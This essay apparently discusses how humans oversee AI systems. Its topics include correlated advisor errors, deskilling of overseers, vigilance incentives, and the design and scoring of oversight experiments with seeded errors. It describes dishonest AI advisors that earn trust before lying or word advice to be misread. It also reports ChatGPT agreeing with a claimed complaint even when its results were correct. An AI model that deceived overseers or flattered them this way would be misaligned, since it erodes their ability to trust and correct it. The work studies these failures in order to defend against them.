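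These figures already allow for help from models of intermediate ability. The weakest model may oversee a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds of success. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80 per cent chance each give only 64 per cent. The estimates come from lines fitted to simplified games in which the models were only acting out their roles. The estimates are therefore better evidence that a wide gap in ability makes oversight hard than of the exact odds in any real job.

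### When advisors agree

An overseer who can't judge the advice may be reassured when two AI systems give the same answer, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each system gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 questions they will agree, on average, on 81 right answers and one wrong one, so one agreed answer in 82 is wrong. If each system shares half its errors with the other, they will agree on 85 right answers and five wrong ones, so one agreed answer in 18 is wrong.

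Copies of the same model share errors. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times and took its most common answer, which was still wrong on 31 per cent of the main test questions. Voting removes mistakes that the model makes occasionally, but not those it makes most of the time. On the questions about deception, the amount of agreement among the 20 answers would have given an overseer almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

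People who consult the same model may also share its errors. Bowman and colleagues combined their four participants' answers by multiplying their probabilities, which treats them as independent opinions. On the exam questions, the combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent for 84 out of 100 questions, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right. Some of this was ordinary overconfidence, but combining answers also helped less when everyone used the assistant. It raised accuracy by less than three points, compared with nearly nine when people worked alone. On the story questions, combining answers helped more when participants used the assistant, possibly because they used it to find different passages and so had different evidence to combine.

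Models from different developers may share fewer errors than copies of one model do. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may have the same blind spots as the systems they monitor, but the study tested only GPT-5-mini and so could not measure this. Until someone measures shared errors for a given task, an overseer should prefer a second check that works differently from the first. For example, a bookkeeper who doubts a chatbot's total will learn more from running an ordinary program that adds up the column than from asking another chatbot.

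## Whether checking skill lasts when AI does the work

Overseers who can check an AI system's arithmetic and code today probably learned how by doing such work themselves. If AI systems do the work instead, these overseers may lose the ability to check it, and their replacements may never develop that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft.

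### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran a process and a human operator watched them. Designers often automated a plant because they thought people were unreliable, but they left the operator the tasks they did not know how to automate. The operator had to notice when the controls went wrong and then take over.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that after years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they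 use often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Software companies are in a similar position, since their senior programmers learned to program before AI systems could do it for them.

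Bainbridge argued from examples and earlier research and did not measure how fast skills fade. The operators she described sometimes had seconds to act, whereas a code reviewer can usually look up a forgotten command. Forgetting what to look for would be a more serious loss for the reviewer.

Overseers can also miss errors for reasons other than lost skill. Suppose three people each approve a spreadsheet with the wrong depreciation rate. The first is a bookkeeper who used to recognise such errors but has lost the skill. The second is a trainee who never acquired it, having only ever approved AI-written accounts. The third is a bookkeeper who could recognise the error but stopped looking after a thousand correct spreadsheets, so more training would do little for her.

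### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers used Python every week but had never used Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then, without AI, took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

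The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 100 experiments. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did.

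The gap was largest on the debugging questions. This is weaker evidence than the overall result because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison in advance and show these scores only in a chart. They suggest that people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. If so, people who used the AI assistant missed the practice that an overseer of AI-written code most needs.

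People who used the assistant to understand the library learned much more than those who used it only to get the work done:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
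| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those choices may not have caused the differences. For example, the people who kept asking it to fix their code may already have been struggling. The highest score also comes from only two people.

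The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would last or the AI group would catch up on its next project. Participants also did not have to find faults in an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which people can use without thinking through a series of questions, but they did not test this.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to mean that novices never become good at their work. Experienced people may have the same problem. Anthropic describes the participants in its study as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. A senior programmer who uses an AI assistant to work with a new library may also fail to learn it well enough to check the code.

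### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill they already have comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

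After the clinics introduced the AI software, they switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, although its plausible size ranged from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

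The study had no comparison clinics without the software, so other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than before the clinics adopted it, so either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for or something else had changed.

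The design also cannot show whether the doctors lost a skill or failed to use it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the software became less motivated and focused without it. That seems more likely than forgetting, since the doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience and had used the software for only about three months.

A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent.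 After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better in the last period than in the first, so they had apparently learned little from using AI, although it helped them while they had it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it during the final measurements. The harm may therefore disappear once people stop expecting help. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of more practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss.

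Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held up, though the doctors were also gaining experience, which makes this result hard to interpret too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI quickly erodes experts' skills therefore comes largely from one before-and-after comparison, and the task in that study, finding growths on a moving image, is quite different from checking a program.

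### Why people miss rare errors

Overseers can keep their skill and still catch a smaller share of errors as the errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI governance, cites earlier research to this effect. Bainbridge gave part of the explanation, citing experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She noted that requiring operators to keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

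An alert overseer may also reasonably start to ignore warning signs when faults are rare. Suppose something looks odd in 60 per cent of faulty spreadsheets and 5 per cent of correct ones. If one spreadsheet in ten is faulty, more than half of the odd-looking ones are faulty, and she will learn to investigate them. If one in 1,000 is faulty, only about one in 84 odd-looking spreadsheets is faulty. After dozens of fruitless investigations, she may start to let odd-looking spreadsheets through, and then she will miss faults she used to catch.

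People whose attention has lapsed may miss problems even when the relevant information is in front of them. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the automatic system had missed. The error rate was around 55 per cent in scenarios where the pilots could have checked the information they needed.

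The economists Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that, under certain payment schemes, paying people to stay vigilant becomes much more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends their result to any scheme that pays only for the accuracy of the final output. Under these schemes, the cost of getting people to make any given amount of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

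Suppose an AI system's answer is wrong with probability p, and an overseer who checks it will catch and correct an error with probability q. The final answer is right with probability 1 − p if she doesn't check and 1 − p(1 − q) if she does, so checking raises the probability of a right answer by pq. If her employer pays a bonus B for every right answer, checking earns her an extra Bpq on average. If she needs at least c to make the effort worthwhile, she will check only if B is at least c/(pq).

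Suppose checking an answer costs her £1 worth of effort and catches 80 per cent of errors:

| AI error rate | Bonus needed for each right answer | Employer's cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £12.50 | About £150 |
| 1% | £125 | About £15,600 |
| 0.1% | £1,250 | About £1.6 million |

The bonus has to be large because an overseer who never checks receives it almost every time anyway. If the error rate falls to a hundredth, the bonus must be 100 times larger and there are a hundredth as many errors to catch, so the cost per error caught rises about ten-thousandfold. The example assumes that the employer can't cut the overseer's basic pay to recover the bonuses, and that she cares only about money. Professional pride would lower the figures, but it would not make checking less tedious when there is almost never an error to find.

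### Skills that can safely lapse

People don't need to keep every skill that a machine takes over. A shopkeeper who has forgotten how to do long division can still keep accurate accounts with a calculator. The World Economic Forum article claims, without evidence, that calculators weakened mental arithmetic over a generation. Even if that is true, the loss does little harm to people whose calculators work. The rigged-calculator experiment showed how vulnerable they would be if their calculators gave wrong answers.

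The comparison with calculators is useful for code only where AI systems are similarly reliable, and users can't establish this from their own impressions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes De Véricourt and Gurkan's theoretical result that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. Someone has to test the AI system on the kind of code in question, including unusual cases, and retest it when the developer changes the model.

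The user must also be able to state exactly what she wants. Pressing 7 × 8 leaves the calculator nothing to interpret. The closest equivalent in programming is a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run. Most programmers never read those instructions. They can rely on the compiler because its job is to preserve the meaning of a program that somebody has already written in full. But an AI system asked in ordinary English to total each member's bill may have to decide what to do about refunds.

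Failures should be obvious, too, as Bainbridge recommended for automatic systems generally. Python programmers can probably safely forget much of the language's syntax, since syntax mistakes often stop the program from running. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax errors with a web search or an AI system. It is riskier to forget to test what a scheduling program does when one class ends just as another begins, because a program that handles this wrongly still runs and looks fine.

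Even where these conditions hold, somebody has to keep the skill needed to test the tool. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model of education, assumes without evidence that basic and advanced skills stay valuable in the job market while AI replaces those in between. If this assumption is right, beginners will have little reason to spend years at the intermediate level, although that may be the only way to become an expert.

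### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge suggested that operators briefly take manual control in every shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. Neither cites a test of whether such practice preserves the ability to oversee a machine.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, because the clinics turned the software on and off by date. Yet they found fewer adenomas in those patients than before. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it, perhaps because doctors who had become less attentive were also less attentive when working unaided.

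Employers may also find it hard to make people practise without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning in the second pilot, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers then recruited through another platform and used screen recordings to confirm that people followed the rule.

Bainbridge pointed out that a simulator cannot include faults nobody has foreseen, so operators need to practise general ways of diagnosing a problem. For programmers, that would mean looking for unfamiliar faults in unfamiliar code, since someone who has memorised past bugs may not recognise a new one.

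Another approach is to keep the AI assistant but design it to teach. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a learning system with an ordinary assistant, in a test run by the system's developers. People who used the learning system had larger immediate learning gains, by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate difference with a plausible range from 0.10 to 1.05. Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. Because the researchers chose which assistant each person used, this is better evidence that the kind of help matters than the six patterns in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where people chose their own approach. But it doesn't show that the learning lasts or that it helps people catch an AI system's errors.

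Periodic testing can at least help an employer work out why an overseer is missing errors. If the overseer finds faults in a test without AI but misses similar seeded errors in her daily work, she has the skill and isn't using it. If she fails the test but passed it two years ago, she has probably lost the skill, and if she has never passed, she may never have had it. No study here tested whether such tests also preserve skill. The nearest evidence is the coding-agent experiment, in which people fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results. They may only have begun to expect traps, but an employer might still welcome that effect if it lasted.

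Seeded errors could also reduce what an employer must pay to keep overseers vigilant. If 5 per cent of items contain a seeded error and an overseer earns £25 for each one she finds, catching 80 per cent of them earns her an average of £1 per item checked, however rarely the AI system itself makes mistakes. The employer would need to deduct something for false alarms so that she didn't reject everything. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. An employer can reduce that risk by telling overseers that some errors are seeded. The employer must also remove any seeded errors that overseers miss before anyone uses the work.

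Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely get to practice stepping in. Employers may find that investment hard to justify, since the training costs just as much when the AI makes fewer errors for people to catch.

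## How to design a test of oversight

Max moved the wrong pawn in the second chess game. Whether the people judging the experiment should treat this mistake as noise or count it as part of the result depends on what they want to learn.

The designers of a test may want to know whether a method of oversight resists dishonest advice. Max could have misread h6 with three honest advisors, so his mistake is noise in a test of that kind. If the designers want to know whether the whole arrangement works, including the people, the advisors, the screen and the deadline, his mistake counts. A bookkeeper who misreads "1.250" and pays the wrong amount loses her employer's money whether or not anyone lied to her. Medical researchers similarly distinguish a drug's effect on patients who take it from the effect of prescribing it to patients who may forget.

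Excluding slips from the results after an experiment is risky, even when the experiment is about deception. A dishonest advisor may word his advice so that it is easy to misread, and excluding the resulting slips would leave out some of the harm he did.

Slips can also make overseers look better than they are. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the AI model had originally got wrong. In four of those, the participant seemed to have misjudged the question, then accidentally entered the opposite of her intended answer and so got it right.

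Experimenters can avoid choosing between the two treatments by recording both what the overseer decided and what she did. After she clicks "accept" or "reject", she writes a sentence giving her decision, and the software doesn't let her change the click. The experimenters score the written decisions and the clicks separately, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the slips affected the results.

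### A crossed design

One of the chess commenters suspected that confusion makes people easier to deceive. Two scores don't show whether this is true. To find out, an experimenter can vary the overseers' skill, the advisors' honesty and whether the overseers take a short course in notation, with a separate group for each of the eight combinations. This works only if skill can be separated from knowledge of notation, which it usually can. For example, an experienced Java programmer may not know Python's symbols, and a beginner can learn them in an hour without learning to program.

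Everyone should hear the same warning that some advisors may lie. If only the groups with dishonest advisors were warned, they would also be more suspicious, and the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the lies from the effect of the warning.

Suppose the groups reject these shares of the faulty outputs (the figures are invented):

| Overseers | Course in notation | All advisors honest | Some advisors dishonest |
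|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | No | 50% | 20% |
| Less skilled | Yes | 70% | 50% |
| More skilled | No | 75% | 60% |
| More skilled | Yes | 85% | 75% |

With honest advisors, the course raises the less skilled group's detection rate from 50 to 70 per cent. Because no one is lying, those 20 points measure the harm from a poor grasp of notation alone. Among less skilled people who took the course, dishonest advisors lower the rate from 70 to 50 per cent, which shows how well the method resists lies when people can read the advice.

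Dishonest advisors lower the rate by 20 points with the course and by 30 points without it. In this example, confusion makes lies more effective, so a test that excluded confused people would understate the danger. If the drop had been 20 points either way, the experimenter could have treated confusion as noise when studying deception.

Among people who took the course and had honest advisors, the more skilled group is 15 points ahead. Knowledge of notation can't explain much of that gap. The 20 per cent in the top row is the relevant figure for an employer whose staff are untrained beginners and whose AI advisors may not be honest.

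To learn whether advisors can replace skill, the experimenter also needs a group of skilled overseers without advisors. If this group rejects 65 per cent of faulty outputs, and less skilled people with the course and honest advisors reject 70 per cent, the less skilled group does slightly better. All these comparisons also need false alarm rates, because a group could raise its detection rate by rejecting more outputs, whether correct or faulty.

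The experimenter can assign advisors and the course at random but can't assign skill. More skilled people may also be older, more confident or more patient, so the design gives weaker evidence about the effect of skill than about the effects of the advisors and the course.

Crossing the factors lets the experimenter use every participant to measure the effect of each factor. With 50 people in each of the eight groups, the experimenter can compare 200 people who had honest advisors with 200 who didn't, then regroup the same 400 to measure the effect of the course. Recchia and colleagues used a smaller version with 192 people, varying whether participants saw arguments for both answers and whether they knew about a possible bonus. An estimate of how much one factor changes the effect of another has twice the uncertainty, so it needs four times as many participants to be equally precise.

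*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes the "agent score difference", which measures how much an oversight method favours AI advisors that tell the truth over those that deceive. This matters if developers use overseers' decisions to train a model, because a method could produce fairly accurate decisions and still reward the model for lying.

### Choosing the participants

Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching in 2021, wanted experts to stay out of the supervision. As Bowman and colleagues describe the rule, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, including existing written material. One of Cotra's examples was to have people who can't program supervise a model that writes short functions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and an AI system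 builds it. An expert evaluates the software but has no part in making it. The researchers can then measure how much worse the software is when a non-expert supervises than when an expert does.

Cotra's rule makes sense for research on systems that outperform everyone, because the overseers of such systems will have no expert to ask. It is too strict for an employer who wants to know how well her bookkeepers check invoices. They can consult tax manuals and colleagues at work, so they should be able to do so in the test. Recchia and colleagues let their freelancers search the Internet, which a strict reading of the rule forbids.

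The course in notation also brings expert knowledge into the test, so it should teach people how to read the material but not where faults usually are.

Experimenters should decide in advance who counts as unskilled. Bowman and colleagues left out two participants after seeing how well they did alone. Their reason was sound, but choosing a cut-off before the experiment would have removed any suspicion that the results influenced the choice. Experimenters should also use different questions for screening and for measuring unaided performance. Some people who score badly on a screening test are unlucky and will do better next time without any help. If their screening scores serve as the baseline, that improvement will look like a benefit of the oversight method.

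General ability tests are a poor substitute for testing people on a sample of the task. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, numeracy accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of 0.25). The questions covered law, medicine and an artificial language, so numeracy would probably better predict how well people check sums. Even so, a test meant to sort people by their ability to check Python should have them check Python code.

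Researchers should also confirm who does the work. Recchia and colleagues allowed substitutes in their second experiment, and at least one participant gave the task to someone else. Such substitution would ruin a comparison between skilled and unskilled overseers.

### Finding out who was fooled

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose idea led to the chess games, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal that some people are easier for an AI system to fool than others. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it fooled the first group. He added that the system must not be able to fool the checkers too or know that they exist, and that the researchers must not try too many times.

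The limit on attempts matters because a useless method will sometimes pass by luck. If each useless method has a 5 per cent chance of passing and researchers try 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Researchers can guard against this by setting aside some material that nobody uses until the final test.

In arithmetic, the hard-to-fool checker can be an ordinary program that recalculates the answer. Code is harder to check, and experts approved faulty tests for SWE-bench Verified. Experimenters should therefore also test the expert checkers with deliberately planted errors. If the experts miss a fifth of these errors, a clean report from them doesn't show that the beginners were right.

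### Time limits as a stand-in for low skill

Hurrying capable people is often easier than finding people who lack a skill. Bowman and colleagues hurried their participants with a five-minute limit on the story questions.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two problems that can be confused under such a limit. In the first, a person would eventually understand what an AI system had done, but investigating every action would take too long. In the second, the action is too subtle for her to understand however long she spends. Shlegeris thinks saving time is the more central use of scalable oversight, and that researchers often reason badly because they have the second problem in mind.

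A time limit imitates only a lack of time. Bowman and colleagues' participants could understand any sentence in the story, but a bookkeeper who has never heard of depreciation could study a wrong depreciation rate all afternoon without noticing the error. If an advisor directs hurried experts to the right line, they may recognise the fault at once, while the bookkeeper would still need an explanation. Experiments with hurried experts may therefore make advisors look more useful than they would be to beginners.

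An experimenter can tell whether people lack time or understanding by randomly giving them 5, 20 or 60 minutes for each output. If beginners catch 20, 45 and 75 per cent of the faults respectively, they mainly lack time, but if they catch 20, 22 and 25 per cent, they lack understanding, or at least can't acquire it within an hour. Offering extra time isn't enough, because people may not use it. Recchia and colleagues told the later participants in their second experiment that they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did.

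The experimenter must also decide whether to limit the time for each output or for the whole job. Only a limit on the whole job tests whether the overseer knows which outputs to check closely. An overseer with three minutes for each of 200 outputs can't choose how to divide her time among them, but if she has the same ten hours for the whole job, she can skim 180 outputs and spend most of her time on the 20 that worry her.

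Shlegeris also distinguished between having too little capacity to check everything and having checks that arrive too late. Hiring more overseers can solve the capacity problem, but it won't help if an AI system must wait an hour for each decision. A test should therefore record how long decisions take as well as whether they are right.

### Single decisions or whole games

A chess game produces one result after up to three hours, and a single move may decide it. Suppose each game contains ten bad suggestions, any of which would lose the game if played. An overseer who rejects each one with 90 per cent probability will reject all ten in about 35 per cent of games. If she rejects each with 95 per cent probability, that rises to about 60 per cent. A small difference in checking makes a large difference to the results, but the experimenter would have to run many games to measure either difference.

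The experimenter could instead collect positions from earlier games, attach a good or bad suggestion to each, and ask the player to accept or reject it. At three minutes each, a player could judge 60 suggestions in the time allowed for one game, and a mistake on one would not affect the next. Spreadsheets and short programs are even better suited to this method, because most don't depend on what the overseer decided earlier.

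Single decisions also make it easier to measure whether people can tell a good advisor from a poor one. A commenter on the chess games suggested starting with a test that involves no deception. A player would take advice from two chess programs of different strength, without knowing which was which, and compare her results with those she got using each program alone. The same test could be run on single decisions. Suppose a bookkeeper makes 60 per cent of her decisions correctly with a weak advisor, 80 per cent with a strong one, and 75 per cent with both. Choosing between them at random would have given her about 70 per cent on average, so she has some ability to tell them apart. In a whole chess game, one bad move can lose, so a player who chose at random would get results much closer to those she got with the weak program alone.

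The disadvantage is that a liar has no chance to earn trust first, as aphyer planned to do in the first chess game. Experimenters can provide that chance by showing people a short sequence of an advisor's work. One group might see a faulty calculation as the advisor's second piece of work, and another might see the same calculation after 15 correct ones. If the second group misses the error more often, trust or boredom is a likely reason. Repeating the test with earlier work from a different advisor would help to show which.

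Many decisions by one person give less information about the average detection rate than the same number by different people, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. If each person makes m decisions, and the correlation between decisions by the same person is ρ, the equivalent number of independent decisions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if 50 people judge 20 outputs each and ρ = 0.1, their 1,000 decisions give about as much information as 345 independent ones.

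### Scoring the decisions

Suppose an overseer judges 200 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. She rejects eight of the faulty outputs and 18 of the correct ones, so she is right about 8 + 162 = 170 outputs, or 85 per cent. Someone who accepted all 200 would be right 90 per cent of the time but catch no faults. Judged by accuracy alone, the overseer is worse than having no overseer, even though she catches eight faults.

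Her detection rate is 8/20, or 40 per cent, and her false alarm rate is 18/180, or 10 per cent. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of how well she tells faulty outputs from correct ones. The measure is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, negative for lower rates and positive for higher ones. For this overseer, d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03. An overseer who rejected outputs at random would have a d′ of zero, however many she rejected.

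Signal detection theory separates an overseer's readiness to reject, called the criterion, from her ability to tell errors from correct work, called d′. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, shows why the distinction is useful. A longer record of how a system reached its answer might make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. Or it might make the overseer readier to reject everything, which would raise the false alarm rate and leave d′ unchanged. Better training might help with the first problem, while clearer instructions about when to reject might be enough for the second.

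Whether the overseer is worth employing depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed fault costs 10. Accepting everything misses all 20 faults, which costs 20 × 10 = 200. The overseer misses 12 faults and raises 18 false alarms, which costs 120 + 18 = 138. She saves 62 units, before subtracting her pay. If a missed fault cost less than 2.25 times as much as a false alarm, accepting everything would be cheaper.

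She could save more by rejecting more. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out how the best criterion depends on costs and benefits. If right decisions cost nothing, she should reject an output when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a faulty output as for a correct one, where

β = (number correct ÷ number faulty) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

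In this example, β = 9 × 1/10 = 0.9. If the standard model with two equally wide bell curves fits her judgements, an overseer with the same d′ of 1.03 would minimise the cost by catching about 73 per cent of the faults and rejecting about 34 per cent of the correct outputs:

| | Faulty outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Right decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 90% | 200 |
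| Reject everything | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 10% | 180 |
| The overseer | 8 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 85% | 138 |
| Same d′, best criterion | About 15 of 20 | About 61 of 180 | 67% | About 115 |

The lowest-loss policy that uses the overseer's judgement is right only two thirds of the time. With these losses, even rejecting everything does better than accepting everything, so accepting everything isn't always the hardest rule to beat. An experimenter should compare the overseer with whichever blanket rule has the lower loss.

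A test of oversight should also compare overseers with people who work without AI. Recchia and colleagues had ten people answer their research questions using only the Internet. They scored 73 per cent, about the same as people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers were useless, but their scores are a reason to ask whether the answers helped.

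Researchers should report results separately for correct and faulty outputs, because an overall score can hide an improvement. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although the arguments made no detectable difference overall. The model had been right on three quarters of the questions, so the questions it got wrong had less influence on the overall score.

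They also need to define "hit" and "false alarm". In *Beyond Accuracy*, a hit means rejecting an error and a false alarm means rejecting correct work. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. The overseer in the example has a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent under the first definition, but 90 and 60 per cent under the second. Her d′ is 1.03 under both. *Beyond AI advice* also counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, so readers can't simply convert its figures into detection rates for all outputs.

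### How many errors to seed

With only 20 faulty outputs, chance has a large effect on the measured detection rate. If an overseer catches eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 19 to 64 per cent. With 100 faulty outputs and 40 caught, the interval is about 30 to 50 per cent.

Experimenters often make half the outputs faulty so that they can measure equally well how often overseers catch faults and how often they flag correct work. But an overseer who finds a fault in every second spreadsheet will probably become more suspicious than she is at work. A half-and-half test is suitable for comparing two methods. To predict how she will do on the job, the experimenter needs a realistic share of faults, and therefore many more outputs to include enough faulty ones.

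Even a perfect score can leave a lot of doubt. An overseer who misses one error in ten still has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30 seeded errors in a test. Statisticians usually rule out only those miss rates that would give such a good result less than 5 per cent of the time, so after a perfect score on 30 errors, her miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of errors gives roughly the same limit, in this case 3/30, or 10 per cent. To show that she misses fewer than one error in 100, the employer would need about 300 seeded errors and no misses.

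A perfect score also makes d′ infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, replacing a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. For 30 out of 30 this gives 98.3 per cent, and with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, d′ is about 3.4. If she had caught 300 out of 300, d′ would be about 4.2. The difference comes from the length of the test, so it is better to report the number of errors and the range of miss rates consistent with that number.

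These calculations apply only to errors like the seeded ones. An overseer who catches 300 wrong totals may still miss a wrong depreciation rate. Experimenters can copy faults that AI systems have made before, but records of those faults will mostly contain the ones somebody noticed. Experimenters should therefore add some silent defects and some correct outputs that look odd, so that overseers can't do well by rejecting whatever looks unusual.

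### Known good, known bad

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a way to seed errors that shows what caused a change in the checker's response. An expert verifies one set of results, then makes a copy with exactly one fact changed. The checker sees each version in a separate conversation. If it objects to the changed version and accepts the original, the changed fact is probably the reason.

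Lavinda, a chemist, used the procedure on ChatGPT in July 2026. Lavinda wrote the verified case for the test, describing an undergraduate-level synthesis of adipic acid. Five other versions each contained a deliberate error. In each conversation, Lavinda first asked for a calculation and a brief evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line search for anything impossible or inconsistent. ChatGPT found three of the five errors at the first stage and all five at the second and third.

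One error changed 2.75 millilitres of the starting material to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted the amount, inferred that another ingredient had run out first, and calculated a yield of 51.2 per cent. The arithmetic was consistent, but the amount was far too large for a student experiment. After the teaching assistant's supposed complaint, ChatGPT identified the unit as probably wrong but kept the 51.2 per cent instead of correcting it to about 55.5 per cent. Lavinda therefore recommends scoring detection separately from repair. This would also suit tests of human overseers, since some programmers in the coding-agent experiment recognised a silent defect but failed to fix it.

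The version with correct results showed the drawback of prompting for doubt. At the second stage, ChatGPT began all six replies, including the one about the correct results, by agreeing that the teaching assistant was or might be right. It kept the right calculation for those results but later called the melting point "almost too good". Without that version, Lavinda would have seen only that the prompting helped ChatGPT find errors.

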